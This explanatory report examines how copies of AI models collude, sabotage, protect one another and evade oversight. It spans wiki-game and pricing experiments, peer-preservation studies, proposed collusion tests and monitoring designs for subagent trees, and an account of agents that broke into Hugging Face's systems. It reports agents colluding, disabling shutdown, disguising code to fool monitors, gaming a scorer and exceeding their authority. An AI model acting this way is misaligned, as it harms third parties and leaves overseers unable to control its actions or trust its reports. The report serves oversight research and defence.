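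1 − (1 − π)^h

With π = 0.1, the formula gives 10 percent for one copy and 57 percent for eight. A fuller version, using only data from pairs, predicted the rates for 4 to 16 copies with a typical error of 1 to 2 percentage points. With 64 or 128 copies, most models colluded more than predicted, partly because copies responded to what others had written. When Tan and colleagues gave pairs of Gemma copies a page from a 64-copy game, the share that posted an answer rose from 20 to 63 percent. Tests on pairs can therefore miss behaviour that appears only in large groups.

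In tests of 14 models with 16 copies each, the rule against sharing answers lowered the collusion rate for eight models and raised it for two. Under the rule, Gemma 3 27B still colluded in 73 percent of opportunities. Copies of Claude Opus 4.6 never colluded under the rule, but shared answers in 55 percent of opportunities without it. Because sharing was not forbidden in that version, the 55 percent measures their ability to find each other, not their willingness to break rules. Claude Haiku 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 rarely used the wiki. The tests with more than 64 copies used only small open models, so they are weak evidence about large groups of stronger models.

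Mixing models made it harder for copies to meet. The probability of choosing the same title was 0.64 for two Gemma copies, 0.30 for two Qwen3-8B copies, and 0.054 for one copy of each. In evenly mixed groups of 4 to 16 copies, the collusion rate was 6 to 15 percentage points lower than the average for the two models' single-model groups. In each mix, copies mostly found pages written by their own model.

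### Fixing prices

In August 2026, Anthropic ran experiments to test for collusion in a market. Between three and eight agents sold goods that cost each of them the same, and each had to maximise its own profit. Anthropic presents the results as an effect of agents acting alike, but doesn't say which model or models it used.

When the agents had a private channel, they began to collude almost immediately. One wrote in the first round that "a price war just burns everyone's margin", and by the third round they had explicitly agreed on minimum prices. When they could not communicate directly, they still matched prices to the penny through a public list of offers.

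The agreed minimum prices are clear evidence of collusion, but the matching prices are not, since competing sellers with the same costs may also charge the same. Matching prices would suggest collusion only if they stayed above the competitive level, and Anthropic gives no figure for that level.

Keppo and colleagues measured how far prices rose above the competitive level, using agents based on DeepSeek-R1 that exchanged no messages. Two identical agents with long-term goals charged 22 percent above that level, while two with short-term goals charged about the competitive price. Prices were 36 percent above the competitive level with three long-term agents, 11 percent with four and 3 percent with five. Collusion therefore broke down once there were enough sellers, whereas in the wiki game more copies made it easier. A seeker in that game needs only one copy to help, while a high price lasts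 only if no seller undercuts it.

Some differences between the two sellers also reduced the price increase. It fell to 10 percent when one had short-term goals and to 7 percent when one had less market data. But when a larger model played a smaller one, the smaller model followed the larger one's lead and prices still rose 21 percent. Replacing some copies with a smaller model may therefore not prevent collusion.

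Acting alike can also destroy cooperation. In Anthropic's repeated prisoner's dilemma, agents that could communicate settled on the same strategy and then all defected at the same time, which sharply lowered their rewards.

Training also affects whether agents collude. In Vending-Bench Arena, Claude formed illegal cartels, which Anthropic attributed to training for business tasks and for resisting hostile agents. Anderson reports that this behaviour disappeared when Anthropic left that training out for Claude Opus 4.8.

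### When copies fight

In Anthropic's experiment with conflicting instructions, copies of the same model sabotaged one another over which programming language to use. Each run had three copies, none of which initially knew about the others. Anthropic did 120 four-hour runs for each model.

Copies of every model soon assumed that the others were deliberately obstructing them. They shut down competing programs, disabled one another's accounts, and disguised malicious code as another copy's work. One copy of Opus 4.6 planned to make its Rust version identify itself as TypeScript so that a rival's monitoring program would leave it alone.

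Copies of Mythos 5 reached a truce in 98 percent of runs, sometimes after one copy had locked the others out and then let them back in. Most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never reached a settlement.

Copies that share weights therefore don't always side with each other. These copies had opposing instructions and followed them, as we would expect if the objection to Bostrom and Shulman is right. But Anthropic doesn't say whether the copies knew that they shared weights, so the experiment can't show how copies would treat a rival they recognised as a copy of themselves.

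A truce can also be collusion. In several runs, the Mythos 5 copies held a contest to see which language performed best, and the losers abandoned their users' instructions. One copy looked for rules that seemed neutral but would favour its own language. The users had not agreed to any of this. In many of the other truces, the copies explained the conflict and asked a person to intervene, which is what an overseer would want.

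Copies with the same goal don't necessarily work well together. Anthropic asked groups of 10 to 80 agents to build a text-based fantasy game in 12 hours. In groups of 80, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 agents proposed 876 and 980 changes to the shared code, but few made it into the game. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview agents avoided conflicts mainly by keeping to their own files. Only Sonnet 5 agents edited shared files extensively and still got most of their changes accepted.

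### Recognising and protecting other copies

Copies might favour one another if they could recognise their own model's writing, but the evidence that they can is mixed. *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?* (October 2026) reported that 13 of 25 open models had internal activity that marked their own messages as theirs. Six of the 13 failed to recognise those messages, and no model without this activity recognised its own. *Strangers to Themselves* (September 2026) described self-recognition as contested, with studies on both sides.

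Some models do well in particular tests of self-recognition. *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (2026) found that Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct could distinguish its own text from that of people and other models with very high accuracy, using only a sentence or two. *From Simulation to Enaction* (Asvin G. and Lindsey, 2026) found that models continued their own answers with more confidence than answers written by another model. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an older finding that models that were better at recognising their own answers also preferred them more. In another older study, models chose the answer that seemed best, whoever had written it.

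These tests compare a model's text with text from people or other models. They don't show whether a copy can distinguish its own text from another copy's, which should be much harder because both come from the same weights. A reviewer that prefers its own writing would probably favour another copy's report for the same reason.

Tan and colleagues tested for such favouritism in the wiki game. They had three models rewrite the same notes and measured how much each version changed what readers posted. After adjusting for some models' notes being more influential overall, they found that readers responded 3.8 percentage points less to notes from their own model. How a note was written mattered more than whether a copy had written it. Presenting findings to the audit's reviewers in a fixed format, with the relevant lines of code, would leave less room for persuasive wording.

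Other studies have tested whether models protect other agents from being shut down. The newest, *Peer Preservation in LLMs: A Replication and Deep Dive* (2026), repeated parts of an earlier experiment with five models. Each model had to either evaluate another agent whose poor results would lead to its shutdown or manage a server that held the agent's weights. The model also saw a record of how well it had worked with that agent.

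The models sometimes raised the other agent's scores, turned off the shutdown setting or copied its weights to another server. They did so more often for agents that had cooperated well. But in tests of four models, they protected a human employee who might be fired about as much as they protected an AI agent. This suggests that the models are generally reluctant to harm a colleague, rather than especially loyal to other AIs. More reasoning raised the rates for Gemini 3 Flash but lowered them for GPT-5.2.

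The original study, *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (2026), found the behaviour in all eight models it tested, at rates of up to 99 percent. It occurred even towards agents that the models recognised as uncooperative. Some models also protected themselves more when another agent was present. Berkeley RDI's *Agentic AI Weekly* (2026) reports that Gemini 3 Pro disabled its own shutdown in 31 percent of runs when another agent existed, but rarely when alone.

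The other agents in these experiments aren't described as copies, so the rates can't show whether copies protect each other more than they protect other models. The rates are still a reason not to tell a reviewing copy that a negative report will end another copy's work.

### A sound test

Researchers can test for collusion in the audit using the situation from the payoff example. Two agents each audit a practice module containing a file they can't open, then review each other's report. Their instructions require them to report any file the other agent did not read, and the software gives each reviewer a full list of the files the other agent opened. Researchers record how often the reviewer approves an incomplete report.

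| Condition | Channel between the agents | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| One copy reviews a recorded report | None | Ordinary mistakes |
| Two copies review each other | None | Cooperation without communication |
| Two copies review each other | Shared folder | Use of a shared environment |
| Two copies review each other | Private messages | Use of direct communication |
| Two different models review each other | Each of the three settings above | Whether copies behave differently |

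The recorded report provides a baseline for how often a copy approves a report with omissions without colluding. The recorded report's author can't return a favour, so approving it is probably a mistake. The recorded and live reports should contain the same kinds of omission, or the comparison will also reflect how easy the omissions are to spot.

Counting how often two copies agree can't replace this baseline. Two copies with identical contexts and no way to communicate are separate runs of the same model, so their choices will match no more often than those of two runs taken from different pairs. To detect cooperation without communication, researchers have to change what a copy gains or what it believes about its partner, for instance by telling it that the partner is a copy, a different model or a simple program.

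One model may be a more lenient reviewer than another, so results for mixed pairs of models A and B should be compared with the average for two copies of A and two copies of B. Suppose private messages raise the rate of wrongful approvals from 12 to 40 percent, on average, in the same-model pairs and from 11 to 25 percent in the mixed pairs. The messages then add 28 percentage points for copies and 14 for different models, so 14 of the 28 points are specific to copies.

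If copies collude, the company can use two more tests from Perrault and Wilder. In one, the partner never learns what the reviewer decided. If wrongful approvals fall, the reviewer was probably giving them to get a favour in return. In the other, the reviewer gains only if the partner's report fails. If the reviewer still approves that report more often than the recorded one, it may be putting the partner's interests above its own. Perrault and Wilder warn that small changes in how a task is presented can greatly change current models' behaviour, so the company should test several versions.

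With 80 pairs in each condition, each counted as one run, the test has about an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise from 20 to 40 percent. The company should also run the communication conditions a few times with all 26 copies, since results from pairs may not hold for large groups.

The right fix depends on the results. If wrongful approvals rise only when copies can communicate, the company should make shared folders read-only and send every report directly to the orchestrator. If copies collude but mixed pairs don't, a model from another developer should do the reviews. If reviewers approve recorded reports as often as live ones, the problem is careless checking, and a program that compares each report with the list of opened files would catch more omissions than any rule against collusion.

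## Monitoring a tree of subagents

Tests on practice modules can only estimate how a group of copies will behave, so the company also has to watch the real audit. The *Technical primer* (2026) from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, defines monitorability as how well people can tell what an AI system is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, outputs and other evidence. In a delegation tree, much of this evidence is in the messages between agents, which never reach the person who asked for the work.

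### What to record

An overseer needs the following record for every agent, shown here for the copy that audits module 7.

| What to record | Example |
|---|---|
| Who started the agent | The orchestrator, at 10:04, on the same model and with read-only tools |
| Its brief | The full text, including "change nothing" and the note about dummy passwords |
| Its actions and their effects | Every file it opened, every command it ran and any change on disk |
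| What it returned | The full report, with two flaws and one failed check |
| What the parent did with the report | Listed one flaw, merged the other with a flaw in module 12, dropped the failed check |

The software that runs the copies should record what they do, since an agent's own account may be wrong or incomplete. It should log effects as well as actions, because a command that looks harmless can still create or change a file. Comparing the working folder before and after the run would reveal such changes.

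The last row is the hardest to fill in, because no tool call records when an orchestrator drops a finding. One solution is to number every finding and failed check, and require the orchestrator to mark each number as listed, merged or dropped, with a reason. A program can then check that no number is missing.

Some products supply parts of the record. In OpenAI's multi-agent service for developers, each agent has a path such as /root/reviewer/tester, which shows which agent started it, and each message names its author and recipient. In June 2026, Codex had an experimental feature for repeated jobs such as audits that started one subagent for each row of a spreadsheet. According to OpenAI, if a subagent stopped without submitting a result, Codex marked its row with an error, so a missing report couldn't be mistaken for a clean one.

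### What single transcripts miss

Suppose the copy for module 14 reports a critical flaw and the orchestrator leaves it out of the final list. The list gives no sign of a problem, and the copy's transcript shows good work. A reviewer can find the omission only by comparing the copy's report with the list.

Other problems appear only when someone compares what two copies wrote. The copies for modules 3 and 9 may each note, accurately, that their module leaves permission checks to the other. Neither note describes a flaw by itself, but together they show that neither module checks permissions. Research has also shown that a harmful task can be split into parts that each look harmless.

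The audit's 26 copies form 26 × 25 / 2 = 325 pairs, too many for a person to compare. Every copy could list the checks its module relies on other modules to do, as the better brief for module 7 required. A program could then match these lists and show a person only the gaps.

### Hidden briefs in OpenAI's tools

In some versions of Codex, users can't read the briefs. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's Codex now encrypts instructions between AI agents*, Codex began encrypting the instructions from a main agent to its subagents in early June 2026. The session history now shows an unreadable string instead of the task. When the article appeared, this affected GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra but not the smaller Luna, and OpenAI had apparently switched GPT-5.5 back to readable briefs. *Regression*, a bug report by the Codex user ignatremizov in OpenAI's code repository, links the problem to a change titled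 "Encrypt multi-agent v2 message payloads", dated 5 June.

OpenAI's documentation confirms the encryption for its developer service, though not for Codex itself. In the sample record, the call that starts a subagent shows a short task name and how much of the parent's conversation the subagent inherits, but the brief and the message the subagent sends back are encrypted. The service covers recent models, including GPT-6.2 Astra, and every subagent uses the same model as its parent, so the subagents are copies of the parent. OpenAI's technical reference allows both readable and encrypted content between agents, which suggests that a readable option is technically possible.

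The Decoder reports that OpenAI had not explained the change, and discusses two possible reasons. OpenAI may want to stop competitors from training their models on the briefs, or to avoid storing readable text on its servers, a precaution it already takes with other intermediate data.

Customers can still see much of what the copies do. Codex users can open a subagent's thread, and developers who supply their own tools can log each call to those tools and which agent made it. But if a copy makes an unwanted edit to a file, the log can't show whether the copy disobeyed its brief or followed bad instructions from the orchestrator.

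The bug report asks OpenAI to keep a readable copy of each brief on the user's computer. Until OpenAI does so, a company could give its agents a logging tool and have the orchestrator record each brief it sends and each copy record the brief it receives. A mismatch would reveal a problem, but matching entries would be weak evidence that the records are accurate, because the agents write both. For the audit, it would be better for the company's staff to write the briefs and start the copies with a script, which is practical because the 20 briefs differ in only a few lines.

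### How many transcripts to read

Consider a larger tree in which a root agent starts five subagents, each of those starts five, and each of those starts five more. It contains

1 + 5 + 25 + 125 = 156

agents. If a reviewer gives each transcript a 10 percent chance of being read, which means about 16 transcripts on average, the chance of reading at least one of b bad transcripts is

1 − 0.9^b

The last column of the table gives the share of transcripts the reviewer would have to read for a 95 percent chance.

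| Bad transcripts | Chance that a 10 percent sample includes one | Share to read for a 95 percent chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 95% |
| 3 | 27% | 63% |
| 78 (half the tree) | 99.97% | 4% |

Copies of a model tend to make the same errors, which weakens a vote among them but makes a small random sample of transcripts a good way to look for shared faults, such as a misleading sentence in every brief or a bad habit of the model. The sample will probably miss a rare fault, such as one copy deleting a file. Finding a rare fault requires checking every transcript or having some way to direct the reviewer to the right one.

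These figures assume that the reviewer recognises a fault when they read it. If the reviewer notices it only half the time, independently for each transcript, the chances in the middle column fall to 5, 14 and 98 percent. A reviewer who never recognises that kind of fault won't find it even by reading all 156 transcripts.

The reviewer can also choose transcripts by their position in the tree. A parent's transcript normally contains the briefs it wrote and the reports it received, so the transcripts of the 31 agents with subagents hold all 155 briefs and reports. Those of the root and its five direct subagents hold 30 of the briefs. These six transcripts are a good place to start, because most of the constraints lost in MasDrift's deepest trees disappeared at the first hand-off. A random 10 percent sample would leave out the root nine times out of ten. But reading only parents' transcripts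 shows what the 125 agents at the bottom reported, not what they did.

### People, automated monitors and alerts

People are best placed to judge whether the work serves the original request, but they read slowly. In the audit's budget, a copy that reads one module writes about 11,000 tokens of notes and reports, or roughly 8,000 words. A reviewer reading 250 words a minute would need about half an hour for that transcript, even without reading the code. Sixteen transcripts would take more than a working day, and 156 would take about 86 hours. The final reports are much shorter, and a person could read all 26 from the audit in about 75 minutes.

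Approval requests also take up people's time. Codex shows which subagent's thread a request comes from and lets the user open that thread before deciding, which helps when there are only a few requests. If 26 copies each make four requests, the user faces 104 decisions and will probably start approving them without looking. Reid and colleagues list oversight that "saturates faster than humans can intervene" among the failures they examine in systems of several agents. For the audit, the company can avoid most requests by giving the copies read-only access and having the software refuse anything else.

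An automated monitor can read every transcript while the agents work. According to UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), developers typically have one advanced AI agent review another's actions and written reasoning. Suppose such a monitor catches 90 percent of bad transcripts and wrongly flags 2 percent of good ones. In a tree of 156 agents with one bad transcript, it raises an average of

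0.9 + 155 × 0.02 = 4.0

flags. A person who reads those four transcripts has a 90 percent chance of having the bad one among them, compared with 10 percent for someone who reads 16 at random. But if only one tree in 20 contains a bad transcript, only about one flag in 70 is correct, and a tired reviewer may start dismissing flags. The monitor should also see the user's request, the agent's brief and the parent's use of the report, or it will miss the same problems as a person who reads one transcript alone.

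Some monitors read a model's visible reasoning, the text it writes while working out what to do. This can reveal a plan before the model acts on it. If a copy writes that it will make up a result for a file it couldn't open, a monitor can catch this before the result reaches the orchestrator.

This kind of monitoring is becoming less dependable. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, a technical report from UK AISI (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), found that many of the properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening, some faster than expected. Reasoning that describes a forbidden plan is still a good reason to investigate, but innocent-looking reasoning is weak evidence that nothing is wrong. Customers may also be unable to read the reasoning. In OpenAI's multi-agent service, it is encrypted, and the option to request a readable summary doesn't work.

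Structural alerts don't depend on reading what the agents write. They count agents, tokens and connections, so they still work when the briefs are encrypted. The software could alert a person during the audit when:

- a subagent starts another agent;
- the tree has started more than the planned 26 copies;
- a copy assigned to one module has used 50,000 of its 60,000 tokens;
- a copy connects to the internet, or opens a file that another copy wrote.

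The second alert has to count all the copies started, not just those running at the time. OpenAI's service allows three active subagents at once by default, but sets no fixed limit on the tree's depth or the total number of subagents. A large tree could therefore run a few agents at a time without setting off an alert that counts only active agents.

The alert on contact should cover shared storage as well as messages. Krishnan's *How to control an agent swarm* (2026) recounts that copies in the Hugging Face incident found one another's notes in a shared file store. Monitoring outside contact is useful whether or not the agents are copies. UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that the institute paused its riskiest tests after agents in one of its cyber tests took action against real people. The institute tightened internet access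 and added real-time monitoring before it resumed most of its testing.

Alerts can't detect a false report by a copy that stays within its limits, and they can go off when a copy is just working on a difficult module. But they need few tokens. They can also stop a runaway tree before a person has read anything, if they trigger the software's stop procedure rather than rely on a message to the orchestrator.

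### When the monitor is a copy

According to *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026), developers often build monitors from their own internal models, and these monitors are now the main oversight of the agents they use internally. A company that buys its agents and monitor from one provider may likewise end up with a monitor that is a copy of the agents.

Such a monitor may miss a flaw for the same reason the worker did. A model from another family made less similar errors in Li and Hai's review tasks, but those tasks didn't involve long transcripts, so its advantage may differ for monitoring.

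A copy can still be a good monitor when it has an explicit rule to apply. In Vaid's experiment, the Luna reviewer had such a rule and no task of its own to finish, and it rejected nearly every cheat. A copy is probably a weaker monitor when the worker's mistake comes from missing knowledge, such as not knowing about a particular kind of login flaw.

The sampling arithmetic suggests how to divide the work. A copy can check all 156 transcripts for rare violations of explicit rules. A model from another family can look for shared blind spots in a small sample. Suppose half the transcripts contain a fault that no copy recognises, and the other model recognises it half the time. If it reads ten transcripts at random, and its misses are independent, the chance that it finds the fault is

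1 − 0.75^10 = 0.94

or 94 percent, while the copy finds nothing in all 156. The other model would do worse if it tends to miss the same examples, but it has some chance where the copy has none.

Using a monitor from a second model family also has drawbacks. The company has to send its code to another provider, which may require a new contract and a check for customer records in the transcripts. It has to test the new monitor and decide how many false alarms to accept. A weaker model may understand less of the code. Neither the company nor the second provider can read briefs that the first provider has encrypted.

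The audit's budget doesn't yet include monitoring. Its 26 copies would use about 1.29 million tokens, so a monitor that read everything once would nearly double the total of 1.5 million. Reading only what the copies write would take roughly 290,000 tokens, about a fifth of the budget. A model from another family could then read five randomly chosen transcripts of single-module audits in full, code included, using another 230,000 tokens. If half the copies shared a fault, it would appear in at least one of the five about 97 percent of the time, though the model would still have to recognise it.

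Before the audit, the company should test its monitoring. monika_j and Hobbhahn propose that independent evaluators check several claims, including that monitors cover every place where agents run, that they would detect serious misbehaviour, and that they can be trusted. Coverage comes first, since a monitor that isn't running can't detect anything. Krishnan notes that OpenAI was not running its usual monitors of the agents' reasoning in the Hugging Face incident.

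The company could test coverage by starting a harmless subagent in every way its software allows, including through a scheduled job, and checking that each one appears in the record. It could test detection by planting an invented result in one practice transcript and a dropped finding in another, then checking whether the monitor flags both. To test whether an outsider could manipulate the monitor, it could add a code comment containing an instruction for any AI reader to approve the transcript. If the monitor follows that instruction, it isn't ready for the audit.

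## Investigating a failure among many copies: the 2026 Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models and datasets. Nobody had told them to. Most of the agents were copies of one model, and many got their tasks from other copies.

Two detailed accounts appeared on 26 August. OpenAI published *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) with a longer technical report. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) worked on OpenAI's premises to study the agents' messages and reasoning for *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Wijk and Cotra work at METR and Greenblatt at Redwood Research, two organisations that study risks from advanced AI. They took no payment, but OpenAI set the period they could examine, supplied the data and could remove non-public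 information from their text. The two accounts aren't fully independent of each other, because OpenAI used the three researchers' findings in its review.

### Separate agents on a shared message board

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a cybersecurity test with 898 tasks. In each task, an agent has to break into a piece of software through one specified weakness and retrieve a secret string called the flag. From 7 July, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each in its own isolated virtual computer, called a sandbox.

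OpenAI launched every agent separately and meant each to work alone. Some early coverage wrongly suggested that the agents had started one another. Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026), for example, included a question based on the assumption that there was a top-level agent with subagents. The agents could still communicate because they all fetched software from the same internal service, where an agent could leave text that others could read.

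About 95 percent of the agents in the attack ran on one internal research model, which OpenAI never intended to release, and about 5 percent ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. The chance that two agents picked at random were copies of each other was therefore about 90.5 percent (0.95² + 0.05²).

The message board was older than the test, as the dates in the two accounts show.

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What people did |
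|---|---|---|
| 12–13 May | During training, one agent left a note asking for a missing file, and others began leaving notes | No reported response |
| Late May | Agents used the notes to help one another reach the internet | An internal team saw an agent using the board |
| 27 June | Agents in an ExploitGym run scanned OpenAI's research network | Responders traced an alert to the run and its message board, but let it continue |
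| 4–7 July | Heavy use by agents knocked out the shared service | OpenAI rebuilt it, which erased the board, and resumed testing |
| 8–9 July | Agents built new boards and began assigning work | No reported response |
| 10–13 July | Agents found leaked Hugging Face credentials and broke in | Hugging Face cut off their access on 13 July |
| 19–20 July | Agents took control of part of OpenAI's research systems | An alert led OpenAI to stop the tests and connect them to the attack |

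Three hours after the first message on the main July board, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had joined the attack. According to OpenAI, they ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

### Work passed from copy to copy

The main board began with a request for help from an agent that had concluded its task was impossible. About ten hours later, a new agent arrived with the same task and a much larger budget. It introduced itself as an exact duplicate and asked for the first agent's notes. The first agent decided that the new agent could take over and posted its findings as a file.

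The brief saved the duplicate from inspecting code that its predecessor had already inspected, but it also passed on a mistake. Agents on the board had quickly found a way to work out the flags without doing the tasks. However, they had concluded from the research paper on ExploitGym that the scorer would check how they had obtained each flag. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so any of them could have passed by submitting the flag.

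An agent's run ended when it submitted, so it could not tell the others what had happened. The founding agent passed the claim that a check existed to its duplicate through its notes, and other agents repeated it. Hundreds of agents then spent days trying to defeat this check, which did not exist. Their agreement was weak evidence for the check, since they were mostly copies relying on the same paper.

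The duplicate soon acted as an orchestrator, directing agents it had not started. In its reasoning, it planned to build a way to delegate, "not own everything". It sent hundreds of assignments, and Wijk and colleagues estimate that these made up about 10 percent of all assignments on the board while it was active. Its share fell from about 20 percent on 9 July to 5 percent on 11 July as other coordinators took over.

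Agents that accepted the duplicate's assignments often passed parts of them on. In a random sample of 30 agents, 9 had received work that originated with the duplicate. Because the sample is small, the true share could be between about 17 and 48 percent, but even 17 percent would be a large share for one agent among 1,200 to reach.

A record of who started whom would show none of this, because every agent would appear as a separate launch by OpenAI. Overseers therefore also need a record of who gave work to whom, including work passed through shared storage.

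Shared weights may have helped the agents cooperate. The agents often understood messages that seemed to contain too little information, and Wijk and colleagues think this may be because they were the same or similar models with similar tasks. Two agents also appear to have independently invented the same kind of personal mailbox, about five hours apart. This resembles the wiki experiments in which copies chose the same page titles, but nobody has run the July test with a more mixed group of models for comparison.

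The agents often failed to cooperate. They used words such as "hold" and "veto" to manage shared files, and sometimes this worked. When the owner of one file stopped responding, a teammate announced a countdown, waited for objections and then replaced the file. The owner later thanked it. Another agent proposed a riskier step, allowed about 40 seconds for a veto and went ahead when none came. Other agents overwrote their peers' work or ignored requests to pause.

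Agents could also post under any name, and one accidentally gave an order under someone else's. On 13 July, some agents began adding cryptographic signatures to their messages. By the end of that day, 19 agents had posted the keys needed to check their signatures and had sent 429 signed messages. At least one recipient seems to have acted on a signed message without checking the signature. A valid signature could show that two messages came from the same agent, but not that the agent had any right to give orders.

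### Agents that gave up their own tasks

Some agents risked their own tasks to gather information for the others. The duplicate assigned recruiters to find agents that had nearly used up their budgets and persuade them to run risky experiments. One agent agreed to try something that might crash it, promised to report back and never did. The others then warned against repeating the experiment. Another agent promised to take part, tried to put it off for two hours and came under pressure to keep its word. It wrote in its reasoning, "We should obey collective."

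In many of these cases, the agents that seemed to sacrifice themselves for other copies thought they had little to lose. They expected to fail their own task because the imaginary check would find the improperly obtained flag in their records. An agent with more to lose proposed one type of experiment but cancelled its own attempt minutes before submitting, because the experiment might have lowered its score.

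The agents' stated reasons for joining the attack also had more to do with their own tasks than with loyalty. Wijk and colleagues had AI agents classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour, allowing several motives for each. They found that 97 wanted access to the scorer or information about it, and 89 wanted solutions or records of other attempts. Only 25 mentioned an assignment or a division of labour, and 21 mentioned helping their peers or the group. Nobody checked these labels in detail, so the large differences are more reliable than the exact counts.

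Agents still helped when they had nothing to gain. Many shared discoveries freely, explicit trades were rare, and the investigators did not notice agents taking from the board while leaving shared work to others. The records can't show whether agents would have been less generous to a different model.

### Agents that refused

Of 533 agents active on the board when the attack took off, more than 90 percent joined in. Many recognised that the attack was outside their task and some called it unethical, but these concerns rarely changed what they did. One agent acknowledged in its reasoning that the attack was out of scope, then continued: "However task impossible, peers doing it."

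A few agents refused. One concluded that another agent's activity was malicious and kept away from it. Others declined after reading the board, and OpenAI reports that some took destructive action to stop the transfer of private data. Agents could also restrain one another. One proposed emailing the owner of a private dataset and asked the group to approve or veto the plan. Another vetoed it as social engineering (manipulating people to gain access), and the first agent dropped it.

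Peer pressure could also push an agent to act. One agent paused because it had no authority to run code on Hugging Face's systems, but when a peer posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, the agent treated the message as authorisation.

No agent tried to alert a person, and a search of all the transcripts found only three to six that considered it. Their reasons for not doing so included that reporting wasn't their task and that they had no user to tell. Some posted about the problem on the message board instead. A developer could remove one of these obstacles by giving every agent a simple way to report problems to a person and stating in its instructions that reporting is part of the job. Agents might still not use it, so the developer would have to test whether they do.

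### Four explanations and the evidence for them

OpenAI says four patterns contributed to the incident: agents kept working on seemingly impossible tasks, cheated to get a reward, communicated without permission and adopted goals from one another. The evidence is stronger for some of these patterns than for others. OpenAI withdrew the internal model after the incident, so the outside investigators could not rerun it with one factor changed.

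The strongest evidence concerns impossible tasks. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board came from this group. An unsolved task was therefore about

(0.93 / 198) / (0.07 / 700) = 47

times as likely to come up as a solved one. Agents with more room to reason were also more likely to use the board.

Impossible tasks can't be the whole explanation, however. If OpenAI launched 20,000 agents, the fewest that "tens of thousands" allows, and spread them evenly over the tasks, about 4,400 would have had an unsolved task. Only 1,200 agents in total joined the board. An impossible task made an agent much more likely to look for a way out, but most agents with such tasks either didn't find the board or didn't use it.

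To measure reward hacking, OpenAI's researchers reviewed a training run that contributed to the internal model. Complex cheating and probing of systems outside the task both became more common as the run went on. Some of this behaviour earned a reward, which would have strengthened it. The review shows that the behaviour existed before July, but not how much of the attack would have happened without it.

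The board contains direct evidence that agents took goals from peers. For example, one agent resumed after reading "GO". But only a quarter of the agents in the sample of motives mentioned an assignment or a division of labour. Most had their own reasons to join once they saw what the others had found, much as the agents in Vaid's experiments copied a cheat without being told to.

### What multi-agent training may have taught

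OpenAI's explanation for the unauthorised communication is the most relevant to self-delegation. OpenAI trains its leading models to start a few subagents and exchange information with them through an official tool. It also trained the internal model specifically for persistence and collaboration between agents. OpenAI believes the model generalised from this training and began to look for collaborators even without the tool.

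The training records fit this account. In rare cases, agents without the tool used improvised channels, often after one agent found notes another had left for itself. Over one training run, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed about the same, but serious cases, such as agents sharing data they were not supposed to, rose sharply.

A simpler explanation could account for much of what happened in July. OpenAI trained the internal model while the May and June boards existed, and says the training reinforced the use of improvised channels. The model may have learned directly that shared storage is a good place to find help. Generalisation is still a plausible explanation for the first notes in May, because agents had no board to learn from yet. To separate the two explanations, OpenAI would have to train similar models with and without multi-agent tasks, in an environment with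 no leaks. It has not reported such an experiment.

The same training may also have made agents too willing to follow orders. On the July board, any agent could post a message that looked like a parent's assignment, though none had authority over the others. One OpenAI researcher told Wijk and colleagues that training in collaboration might explain why agents followed such requests, but their investigation did not cover the question.

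If this is right, models have to learn to tell an authorised assignment from an imitation. Simply training them to cooperate less would interfere with delegation, which depends on subagents doing what their parent asks. Developers could measure this ability by giving an agent the same requests from its real parent and in a stray file, then comparing how often it complies in each case.

### A similar case with Mythos 5

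A smaller incident in the same month suggests that the pattern isn't limited to OpenAI's models. UK AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a cybersecurity exercise with seven models. In 10 of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people or organisations. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of these in 9 of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs. Most of the 19 actions came from a sustained effort by one Mythos 5 agent.

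That agent left public messages offering to collaborate with others on the same exercise, with instructions for reusing accounts it had created. Later agents found and used them. ITPro's *Anthropic’s Mythos AI tried to dupe devs in social engineering attack* quotes a security expert who called such collaboration a serious concern. The collaboration was far more limited than in July's attack on Hugging Face. UK AISI describes agents reusing what another had left behind, with no large group dividing up work, and does not say whether the later agents were also copies of Mythos 5.

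Difficult tasks again contributed to the failure. Errors in some prompts led agents to believe that they could not succeed within the rules, but some agents broke the rules even when they had everything they needed to complete the task. UK AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access, so they did not escape from their sandbox. Together, the two cases are stronger evidence that persistent agents will use whatever their predecessors leave behind than that any one developer's training is responsible.

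### Missing safeguards and later changes

OpenAI ran the July tests without several protections that its customers' agents have. It had turned off the filters that block dangerous cyber activity to measure what the models could do. The agents also lacked the usual product instructions and the second model that reviews risky actions. In a test it built later, OpenAI found that the standard instructions and software reduced attacks on infrastructure more than a hundredfold. These were preliminary experiments on one type of task, so the reduction may be smaller on other tasks.

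OpenAI says its current monitoring of agents' reasoning, which was not running on these tests, would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. That estimate is probably optimistic, because OpenAI improved its monitors after it knew what to look for. People had also missed or played down earlier warnings. An internal team saw the board in May and responders learned of it in June, but the leaders who handled the July outage did not know about it or did not see why it mattered.

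OpenAI has since made several changes:

- It requires monitoring of reasoning in all training and tests where models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools.
- It expects staff to pause an activity after a severe alert if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.
- It removed the shared software service from the research sandboxes, and is building stronger barriers between them.
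- It is training models to distrust unauthorised instructions and to stop safely when a task is broken.

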